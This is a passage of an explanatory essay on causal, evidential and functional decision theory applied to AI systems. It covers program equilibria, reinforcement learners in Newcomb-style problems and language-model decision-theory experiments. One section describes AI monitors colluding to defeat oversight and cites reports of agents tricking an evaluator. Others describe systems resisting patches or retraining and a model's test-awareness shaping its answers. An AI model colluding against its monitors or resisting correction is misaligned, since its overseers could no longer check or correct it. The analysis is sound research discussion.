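One game was a prisoner's dilemma among 10,000 agents. Each player scored 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected, while a lone defector scored 10 and a lone cooperator 1. A third of the agents followed FDT, a third always cooperated and a third always defected, as CDT agents would. Before choosing, each player received a signal of the opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperated only with opponents who appeared to follow FDT. They averaged 6.8 in the first generation, against 6.1 for the CDT agents and 3.1 for the cooperators,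 and came to dominate the population.

FDT's advantage depended on the signal's accuracy. At 60% or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. FDT agents began to win at about 65%. When CDT agents started with a majority of about nine to one, FDT agents eventually took over, but only if mutation occasionally created more of them.

This game isn't fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. The signal identified a player's type, so a CDT agent who decided to cooperate would still have looked like a CDT agent, and FDT opponents would still usually have defected against her. The population also contained no impostors who looked like FDT agents but defected, though they would have earned more than the FDT agents they met. The study also left out EDT, on the grounds that it was flawed and unpopular. EDT agents who could recognise one another would probably have cooperated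 too, so the game gives little reason to prefer FDT to EDT.

The study's version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is a better test, because the predictor forecast the agent's act rather than her type. The boxes held $10,000 and $1,000, and the predictor was 99% accurate. FDT agents quickly took over, even when the population began with none and they could arise only by mutation. With these sums, one-boxing pays more on average if the predictor is more than about 52.6% accurate. Below that, FDT agents take both boxes and earn the same as CDT agents. When the program chose the sums and the accuracy at random, FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs. A causalist would have expected these results, since evolution selects dispositions and she already agrees that a disposition to one-box can pay.

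In the last game, each player guessed a number from 0 to 100 and tried to match two-thirds of the average guess. With equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and players who guessed at random, the FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly right, and the CDT agents guessed 23.68. FDT agents eventually made up about 78% of the population. But the program had the CDT agents ignore one another's guesses, which the study itself describes as "perhaps rather shallow". CDT doesn't require this. In a large population, a CDT agent can predict what the other CDT agents will guess while treating her own guess as independent of theirs. If the CDT agents had done so, they and the FDT agents would all have correctly guessed 20.

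## Writing programs that other programs can predict

Anyone with a copy of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly by running the copy on the same input, whereas predicting a person with even 99% accuracy would take an extraordinary predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect AI systems to face Newcomblike problems often, with each other and with their programmers, who regularly act on guesses about what a system will do.

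*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) points out that people can also copy an AI agent, branch it into several versions or train it further, so it will meet others that resemble it to varying degrees. Two agents may even use the same module to make decisions, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) argues against assuming that their choices are independent. Agents built on the same model may also fail together, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found only limited evidence of this in deployed systems.

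### Why testing is not enough

Soares and Fallenstein argued that designers of very capable AI systems need a theory of good decisions because no set of tests can cover everything such a system will encounter. Their example is an evolutionary algorithm that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have produced one in a simulation, but on real hardware it turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers.

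Soares and Fallenstein wanted an exact procedure that takes a description of any situation and identifies the best act. Nobody could run this procedure, but designers could judge practical methods by how closely they approximate it. By 2015, three things were still missing:

- a way to assign probabilities to unsettled mathematical claims
- a way to find every copy and near copy of an algorithm in a description of the world
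- a theory of logical counterfactuals

Logical induction largely met the first aim in 2016, except for outputs that an agent never produces. The other two aims remain unmet because FDT's formula requires a graph to identify the best decision, and nobody has a general method for drawing that graph.

Soares and Fallenstein suggested that if the problem proved too hard, designers might ask the system to work out which decision theory people would have wanted it to have. They would first have to trust it with that question. Even an intelligent system, if it started with CDT, would repair only part of its decision theory on its own.

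### Two predictors and a rewrite at 7 a.m.

Suppose an AI system follows CDT and gains the ability to rewrite its own code at 7 a.m. (the time is from Arbital). At 9 a.m. it will face two Newcomb problems, each with a different predictor. One predictor copied its code at 6 a.m., and the other will copy it at 8 a.m. Both predictors are 99% accurate, and the early one works out how the system will change its code at 7.

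The rewrite can affect what the later predictor sees, so the system counts that predictor's forecast among the rewrite's effects. A rule of taking one box is then worth $990,000 on average and a rule of taking both is worth $11,000, so the system writes itself a rule to take one box in the later predictor's problem. The early predictor already has its copy of the system, and nothing that happens at 7 can change that copy. The usual causal argument therefore applies to the early predictor's problem, and the system writes a rule to take both boxes there. The early predictor foresaw this and has probably left the opaque box empty.

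| | Code copied at 6 a.m. | Code copied at 8 a.m. | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT, never rewritten** | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| **CDT, rewritten at 7 a.m.** | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **FDT** | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

The two predictors are equally good at forecasting what the system will do at 9. The rewritten system treats them differently only because they copied its code at different times. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, which takes its title from the name for such a successor, adds that any agents the successor builds will treat the same moment as special. In this example, those agents would also distinguish predictions based on code copied before 7 a.m. from those based on code copied later.

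Soares and Fallenstein describe the same pattern with copies. A CDT agent will be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy, in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the agent can rewrite itself before the copying, it will become a cooperator, but if it can do so only afterwards, it will stay as it is, because it treats its copy's decision about rewriting as independent of its own.

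How a CDT agent rewrites itself also depends on the problems it expects. If it thought predictors would reward choosing in alphabetical order, it would rewrite itself to choose that way.

A CDT system may also do better than the table suggests if the early predictor runs the copied code. As in Neal's argument, the system might itself be the simulation at 7 a.m., and if it cares about the original's winnings, this possibility can be reason enough to write a one-boxing rule. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* considers whether an agent should reason this way even about a predictor that doesn't literally simulate it.

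### Building in CDT and expecting it to stay

If a CDT system can change its own code and expects to meet predictors, CDT itself recommends that it stop following CDT. A designer therefore can't expect such a system to keep using the theory.

Preventing a CDT agent from editing its code may not stop it from binding itself, because it can also do so through others. In another of Arbital's examples, a CDT agent pays $100 to have an assistant threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. Once the predictor has made its prediction, the agent would pay another $100 to make the assistant go away.

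The rewritten system would also remain vulnerable to anyone who had obtained its original code. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, such a person can demand $100 million and threaten $150 million of damage. A CDT system that expects to be threatened whatever it does would prefer to remain able to pay, so it might spend $49 million to avoid a patch that would make it refuse. A designer who finds the flaw late may therefore have to correct it against the system's preferences.

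A causalist can accept all of this without giving up CDT. *Can you control the past* describes a superintelligence that pays millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio. That belief might be worth acquiring even though it is false. Likewise, a reason to stop following CDT isn't evidence that CDT is false. But a designer needs to know what the system will do, and even a correct theory is little help with that if the system soon replaces it.

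Designers who want to restrict an agent's reasoning for safety face the same difficulty. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes an agent that assumes its acts have no influence on other agents' decisions. In one of the paper's test problems, the agent can choose its own algorithm, and the desired result is that it does not change it.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, an FDT agent facing fair problems has no reason to replace FDT. This helps a designer who wants the agent to keep using the theory, but the agent may also keep any mistakes in how it decides what depends on its algorithm.

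### FairBot

Anyone who writes a program for others to read is in the same position as the system at 7 a.m. facing the later predictor. The code is written before the prediction and causes it, so even a causal decision theorist has reason to write a program that others will cooperate with.

Researchers study programs that predict each other in open-source games, where each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and returns an act. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs where no player can do better by changing only her own program. The game here is a single prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs.

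| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Program cooperates** | 2 each | program 0, opponent 3 |
| **Program defects** | program 3, opponent 0 | 1 each |

A program called CliqueBot cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

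*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that choose their moves based on what can be proved about their opponents. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. One program, FairBot, cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

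When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Löb's theorem, which led the program in the five-and-ten problem to take the smaller bill, guarantees that both cooperate here, even though these conditions seem circular. The two programs need not have the same code.

1. If there is a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates, FairBot 2 finds it and cooperates. The reverse is also true.
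2. Suppose there is a proof that both cooperate. Then there is a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates and a proof that FairBot 2 does.
3. By step 1, both cooperate.
4. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate. Peano arithmetic can prove this from the two programs' definitions.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore proves that both cooperate.
6. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so it cooperates.

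The two can be written in different programming languages, and they can even search for proofs in somewhat different formal systems.

The result depends on FairBot cooperating when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. CupodBot instead cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more trusting. The proof is the same argument with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged throughout.

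Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used this symmetry to settle the open problem of what happens when CupodBot meets a FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a certain length. Exchanging the two words throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length, so a program and its mirror image must do opposite things when they meet. FairBot can't cooperate with a program that defects against it, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

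### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because it can easily prove that CooperateBot will cooperate. FairBot gets 2 but would have gotten 3 by defecting. Against DefectBot, which always defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects, so each gets 1.

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take advantage of CooperateBot while still cooperating with FairBot. It cooperates only if it finds both of these proofs:

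- a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
- a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, in Peano arithmetic with an added axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent

PrudentBot needs the added axiom to handle opponents like FairBot, which defects against DefectBot because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent theory would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Without the added axiom, PrudentBot therefore couldn't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

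PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, which fails the second condition because it cooperates even with DefectBot, and against DefectBot, which fails the first. FairBot and other PrudentBots meet both conditions, again by Löb's theorem. The table shows what the program in each row gets.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
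| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot by comparing it to a cold virus. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost never does. Someone with a cold can therefore be described as playing a prisoner's dilemma against a cooperator, yet nobody thinks she should repay the virus by infecting her friends. The argument seems right for viruses, but a designer may still prefer FairBot, which cooperates with unconditional cooperators, if those cooperators are trusting customers.

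No program, including PrudentBot, is the best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

### Finite proofs and simultaneous searches

Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results meant that sufficiently intelligent agents would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. They answered "no, not yet", because the programs need a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and their searches might take impractically long.

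The 2016 paper on bounded agents proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so FairBots with finite resources also cooperate if the length limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues specified an exact proof system for such programs and checked their results with the proof assistant Lean. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a relative of FairBot that looks for a proof that *if* it cooperates, its opponent will too. Two of these programs also cooperate with each other.

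Searching for proofs about large software is still impractical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead uses language models to read an opponent's code and infer what it does. This is more practical but loses FairBot's guarantee, because an opponent could mislead the model.

Another line of work tries to remove FairBot's "otherwise defect" rule, which requires a program to stop searching at some point and assume that no proof exists. In late November 2026, transhumanist_atom_understander proposed that a program should search for reasons to cooperate and reasons to defect at the same time, and act on whichever proof it finds first. The first attempt failed because the program could never find a proof for defecting unless arithmetic was inconsistent. It cooperated with CooperateBot and with itself, but ran forever against DefectBot.

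*Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (2026) presented a second version on December 3. This program cooperates if it proves that a proof of its opponent's cooperation exists. It defects if it proves that a proof of its opponent's defection comes before any proof of its own. It cooperates with itself and defects against DefectBot, so both kinds of search can now succeed. But it also cooperates with CooperateBot, so it behaves like FairBot rather than PrudentBot. transhumanist_atom_understander found the two conditions by brute force and has no principled reason for them.

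### What designers gain

Programs like FairBot can reach agreements without a court or a shared history, and an FDT agent goes further by cooperating even when nobody will read its code before acting. This could help the people who build such systems. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI system in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy. Suppose they cooperate exactly when they predict that it will. With the payoffs above, the system averages

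- cooperating: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
- defecting: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

If the programmers' predictions are more than 75% accurate, an EDT system cooperates, and so does an FDT system whose reasoning they model to predict it. A CDT system defects unless it has committed to cooperating before the programmers examine it.

FDT agents also resist many threats, as in mechanical blackmail, but an agent that predicts others well can still lose to someone stubborn. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and an AI agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent uses an early, proof-based form of updateless decision theory and can simulate the person completely. The person knows that the agent predicts well and writes 9, and the agent foresees this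 and writes 1.

Arbital suggests a partial remedy for a similar game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. An agent that considers $5 fair could accept a lower offer of *q* dollars with probability (5/(10 − *q*))^1.01. It would then accept $1 about 55% of the time. A proposer who tried to keep $9 would average about $4.97, slightly less than the $5 from an even split, and so would gain nothing by making a low offer.

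But 45% of those offers would leave both players with nothing. Arbital discusses extending the idea to a game with nuclear weapons, where the agent would cause the worst outcome just often enough to make extortion unprofitable. The agent's makers would suffer that outcome too, so they might well prefer an agent that gives in.

### What designers lose

Cooperation between AI systems is a problem when their job is to check each other. Some proposals for keeping AI under control have one system monitor another, or have two systems challenge each other's arguments. Suppose each system would gain by reporting the other, but both would prefer that neither reported than that both did. Duclaux and colleagues point out that this is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation means collusion against the designers. If the two systems were FairBots, the proof that they cooperate would also show that the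 monitoring fails.

They also studied programs with only partial information about their opponents, such as an opponent's model family. In their experiments, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in a model of evolution where successful programs spread. They proved that if each player can always change what its program does without the opponent being able to tell, the pure equilibria have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, so both players defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

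Designers could therefore make collusion harder by limiting what systems can learn about each other, while keeping the code open to human inspectors. This is difficult with copies, because a system that learns only that its partner is an exact copy facing the same inputs can already predict that they will choose alike. Under EDT or FDT, that can be enough for it to cooperate. CDT monitors have an advantage here, since CDT gives them no reason to spare a copy. But they would lose this advantage if they could rewrite themselves before being copied, or if they could show each other their code before committing to a program.

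Duclaux and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that OpenAI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and that some ended their own runs to get information for others. These reports show that collusion is a practical concern, but they don't show that the agents reasoned in any of these ways.

An agent that keeps every commitment it would have been good to make is also harder to oversee, because its makers never wrote those commitments down. They may discover one only when they tell the agent to pay a blackmailer and it refuses. If they warn the agent that they will retrain it, it might also treat the warning as a threat to resist. Arbital acknowledges that nobody has a full definition of blackmail that would rule out such mistakes or stop agents from changing their own goals to make their threats look sincere.

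Choosing CDT would not reliably prevent this, because a CDT system that can rewrite itself may adopt similar commitments towards anyone who examines it later. Controlling whether systems can change their own code and what they can learn about each other seems safer than relying on any of the three theories.

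## What learning systems and language models do when they are predicted

Developers don't program most AI systems to follow CDT, EDT or FDT. They train a system by strengthening whatever behaviour earned high scores, and the resulting system may one-box or two-box without anyone intending either. Its choice depends on how much the predictor can foresee and on what the training process scores.

### Learning from average rewards

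In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. One of the simplest learners tracks the average reward from each of two acts. It usually picks the act with the higher average and occasionally tries the other.

Suppose this learner plays Newcomb's problem thousands of times against a predictor that is right 99% of the time about each choice, including the occasional experiments. Its average reward for each act approaches the expected reward that EDT calculates, because the average over the occasions when it chose an act estimates the expected reward given that act. The learner therefore one-boxes. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) found that unmodified standard algorithms reached the solution with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's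 problem.

A predictor may not be able to predict each choice. Someone who has read a program's code may know that it one-boxes 90% of the time, but not what its random number generator will produce today. A learner can still come to one-box against such a predictor if it keeps an average payoff for each *policy* instead of each act. It one-boxes nearly always for a while, then two-boxes nearly always for a while, and records a far higher average payoff for the first policy.

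### When the predictor knows only the odds

Most standard algorithms keep a separate average reward for each act. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) analyzes such learners when the predictor knows their policy but can't foresee the individual choice. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the small box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The opaque box is full with probability *p*, the learner's current probability of one-boxing. One-boxing then yields 10*p* on average, and two-boxing yields 10*p* + 5.

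| Chance of one-boxing | Average from one box | Average from both | Average overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| **90%** | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| **50%** | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| **0%** | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A learner that starts in the second row finds that two-boxing has averaged 14 and one-boxing 9, so it two-boxes more often. That lowers both averages, but two-boxing stays 5 ahead in every row, so the learner keeps moving down the table until it earns half of what it could have. It mistakenly credits the 14 to the act of two-boxing, although the predictor filled the box because of the learner's habit of one-boxing. The predictor can't foresee the learner's experiments, so they make the act independent of the forecast, just as do(A) does, and the learner ends up two-boxing, as CDT recommends.

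Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this for any learner that in the long run nearly always picks the act it estimates to be best, and whose estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. If such a learner settles on a policy, that policy is ratifiable, meaning that no other act looks better while the learner follows it. If another act did look better, the learner would eventually move away from the policy. The learner can keep one-boxing only if it stops experimenting too early to learn what two-boxing would have paid. Against an opponent who follows the same policy, the ratifiable policies are the Nash equilibria, so two copies of the learner in a prisoner's dilemma can only settle on defecting.

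The learner may not settle. In Death in Damascus, with survival worth 10 and a Death who knows only the traveller's odds, the one ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns 5 on average. A learner that nearly always goes to the city with the better record never follows this policy. It stays in Damascus until its record there is poor, then moves to Aleppo until the same thing happens there. It earns almost nothing, because Death is nearly always in the city it currently prefers. Over thousands of journeys, it goes through the same changes of preference that Skyrms's agent goes through while deliberating, but unlike her it never settles.

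Learners that choose more randomly when the averages are close can do better. In a variant where dying in Aleppo is worth 5, the best policy is to go there two-thirds of the time, and simulated learners of this kind reliably found it if they reduced this randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which such a learner almost surely never settles, because the rewards push it away from the only ratifiable policy when it gets close. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where a loss subtracts ten times what a win adds, simulated learners went round in cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but could not prove, that the cycling continues forever.

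Bell and colleagues give the practical example of a company whose self-driving test car chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving gets better results. The company then sells thousands of careful cars, and people learn that these cars always give way and start cutting them off. Careful driving now takes longer than it did in the experiment and loses some of its safety benefit. Training a system to estimate the value of whole policies might fix this, though Bell and colleagues leave open how practical that is.

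A system's behaviour also depends on where its reward comes from. An overseer may score each choice by its expected value instead of waiting for the outcome. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency*, shows that two decision theories then guide the system, its own and the one the overseer uses to calculate the scores. Which one describes the system's behaviour depends on the situation.

### Planning for the worst case

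A system can also plan over policies from the start. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent is based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to act when the true state of the world may not be among one's hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every hypothesis a probability and averages over them, but an infra-Bayesian agent does this only where it has grounds for the probabilities. Elsewhere it keeps a set of hypotheses without weights and judges each policy by the hypothesis that is worst for that policy.

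Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution, a scale λ and a constant *b*, and it values a policy at λ × (expected reward) + *b*. In each round, the agent

1. calculates the value of every policy on a finite list under every member of the set, and keeps the lowest figure for each policy
2. picks the policy whose lowest figure is highest, and draws an act from it
3. updates each member of the set on what it observes.

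The third step uses the constant *b*. When an observation rules out some course of events, the agent moves the value it had attached to those events into *b* instead of discarding it. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made before the observation, much as an FDT agent in front of transparent boxes still takes into account situations she can see she isn't in.

In the Newcomb test, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The predictor read the agent's probability of one-boxing and had an accuracy α between 50% and 100%. Compared with always two-boxing, always one-boxing raises the average payout from the opaque box by 10 × (2α − 1) dollars but forfeits the $1 in the transparent box, so one-boxing is better when α is above 55%. At 90% accuracy, one-boxing earns $9 on average and two-boxing earns $2. The agent one-boxed above the threshold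 and two-boxed below it, earning the best possible average at every accuracy.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The programmers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no rival hypotheses to be pessimistic about. It one-boxed because it scored whole policies with the forecast included, and any planner that scored policies this way would also have one-boxed. Aryal and colleagues say that their agent outperforms "classical decision theory agents" here, but they compared it with what CDT would recommend and did not run a rival program. They also grant that EDT one-boxes in this problem, though they think it does so for the wrong reason.

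One experiment compared an infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents on a problem with no predictor. The agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, the better lever also has some chance of losing the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent does not assign one. Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best policy for someone who knows whether the world is risky.

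| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **99%** | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| **99%** | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| **99%** | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| **1%** | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| **1%** | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

With the wrong expectation, a Bayesian agent that explored by Thompson sampling, a standard method that acts on hypotheses drawn at random according to their probability, did hardly better (a median of 595.2). Caution therefore protects against a badly mistaken prior but worsens results in a world that is mostly safe. The agent's advantage in Newcomb's problem came from a different part of its design, so these results don't bear on that problem.

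### Skill and attitude in language models

Language models train on large amounts of text, including a good deal of the literature on Newcomb's problem, before they train on rewards, so researchers can ask them questions about the problem directly. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions for this, now known as DTBench. The research group Epoch AI counts 537 questions, most of them original. Of these, 407 test skill and have right answers, for example about what CDT would recommend in a given story. The other 130 test attitude, such as whether the model itself would take one box. Random guessing gets 40% of the skill questions right, and a perfect reasoner should score close to 100% because a second expert checked every answer.

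A model's understanding of Newcomb's problem should be measured separately from its preferred decision theory, because a model that two-boxes may be a convinced causalist or may have misunderstood the problem. In 2024 the more skilful models leaned further towards EDT. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a post from early 2026, tested newer models on Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, and reports that they one-box and smoke. It also reports that one-boxing correlated with higher scores on general tests of ability. FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking, but an evidentialist who accepts the tickle defence would also choose both.

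Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one language model, reports the same link between skill and favouring EDT in the company's recent models. Both also rose when a model had more computation for thinking. But the questions only compare EDT with CDT, and FDT gives the same answer as EDT on most of them. Anthropic therefore looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had worked out what FDT or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it followed FDT in 10. This suggests that the model leans towards FDT as it understands the theory, but no expert had labelled which answers FDT actually recommends.

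An earlier model fits this picture less well. Emery Cooper reviewed 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. Cooper thinks EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT can't explain the model's disagreement there. In one of these, a disguised smoking lesion problem, the model chose the equivalent of not smoking, although both theories, with the tickle defence, give smoking as the answer.

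Cooper had already set aside 16 further questions as confounded. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* quotes one about whether an assistant must warn a programmer after noticing that a program will learn to behave more like a causalist than an evidentialist. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But someone could easily say no without favouring CDT, perhaps because the difference seems unlikely to matter.

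### Training a model to defect against its copy

Anthropic also mentions an argument that reinforcement learning should push models towards CDT, because many reinforcement learning algorithms select acts that *cause* high reward. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) tests this on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model was told in its prompts that it was playing against another instance of itself. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1.

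For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 answers and gave each the average score it would have earned against the other 15. Training then strengthened the answers that beat the group's average. If 8 of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and averages −1/15, while each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and averages 16/15. The group's average is 0.5, so training strengthens defection, even though every answer would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. This is a different kind of algorithm from the ones Bell and colleagues studied, but it fails in the same way. Random variation makes some copies defect while others cooperate, and training credits defection with points that came from the policy's tendency to cooperate.

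Training on the game also changed Kimi's answers to philosophical questions. After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from EDT to CDT and 2 changed the other way. Kimi never agreed before training that cooperating with one's twin was irrational, but it agreed 18 times out of 20 afterwards.

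The experimenters designed the training to produce the effect with few resources, and they doubt that any developer would train a product on games so close to the twin dilemma. In more ordinary training with several agents, the push towards CDT could be much weaker. One reader who prefers FDT thought that FDT should probably recommend defecting in this set-up. If so, the defections need not be a sign of CDT. The changed answers to abstract questions are harder to explain this way.

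### Telling a model how similar its opponent is

Real-world agents will rarely be exact copies of each other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026) told nine language models that they were playing a game against an agent with a similarity score between 0% and 100%, and recorded how often they cooperated, with ten samples for each score. When the prompt for a prisoner's dilemma included nothing about similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time.

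When the prompt included a score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning, as a causal decision theorist would, that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% and never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

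The models that cooperated mostly gave selfish reasons. Many read the score as the probability that the other player would do the same thing as the model. In the payoffs used for FairBot, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. An agent expecting mutual defection would therefore gain by switching to cooperation if 2*b* > 1, where *b* is the chance that the other player switches too. This puts the threshold for *b* at a half, somewhat below the score at which the models cooperated fully.

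Control prompts show that, for several models, the similarity score worked partly as a cue to be friendly rather than as evidence. When the prompt said that a score existed but was currently unavailable, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 still cooperated. Other prompts said that the score came from comparing the two agents' random die rolls or coin tosses, which are no evidence about what either agent will choose next. Of the five models tested on this, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated such scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Cooperation changed little with whether the score was said to come from moral dilemmas, personality tests or questions about Newcomb's problem. Presenting the same information as a difference score instead of a similarity score made some models cooperate much less.

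The experimenters then measured similarity properly, in two ways. They gave two models the same questions and, in most cases, counted how often the answers agreed, or they showed a model its opponent's answers and reasoning and let it judge how similar they were. When similarity was measured by agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge, the models were so dissimilar that they nearly always defected, and their average payoff was 1.02. When it was measured by agreement on moral questions, the average was 1.73. But when the models judged similarity themselves from answers and reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam, they rated each other as highly similar and averaged 1.62. Seeing another model's explanation seems to make that model look similar even when its answers differ, which would make self-assessed similarity easy to exploit.

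### Answers, described games and real choices

A model can endorse a theory, follow it in a story and ignore it when its choice has consequences. In the Kimi experiment, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct theory 100 times out of 100. That result measures a stated view, and the arguments for FDT appear many times in models' training data. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 the story of XOR blackmail, the model worked through the theories, identified the story as coming from Yudkowsky and Soares, recalled their argument, and wrote "The expected answer: No." Its refusal to pay may reflect good reasoning, memory or a guess about what the examiner wanted, and the transcript isn't enough to tell which. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its answer.

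A model's stated views also shift with the wording of the question. After its training, Kimi described cooperation with a twin as irrational in 18 of 20 answers, but when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered no all 20 times. The name LessWrong seems to have prompted it to generate the arguments for cooperation, which then changed its answer.

Games described in a prompt get closer to behaviour, but they have the same weakness. The experimenters chose their 32 training prompts so that Kimi's initial willingness to cooperate would vary, and it did, even though every prompt described a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. A model that applied a decision theory consistently would not change its choice according to whether the players were market vendors or something else. The points in these games also have no value outside them, so a model that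 writes "cooperate" gives up no money, and no user is worse off if its twin defects.

The score has consequences only in training, where it changes the model, and there Kimi learned to defect. That is evidence about what the training rewarded, but not about what a deployed model would do for a user with money at stake. A better test would give two models a real task in which each could spend some of its own budget to help the other, in a setting unlike any published thought experiment. It would vary whether the models were copies and tell them truthfully whether they were. If their choices depended on whether they were copies, and not on whether their coin tosses matched, that would be much stronger evidence of a decision theory than any number of answers to Newcomb's problem.
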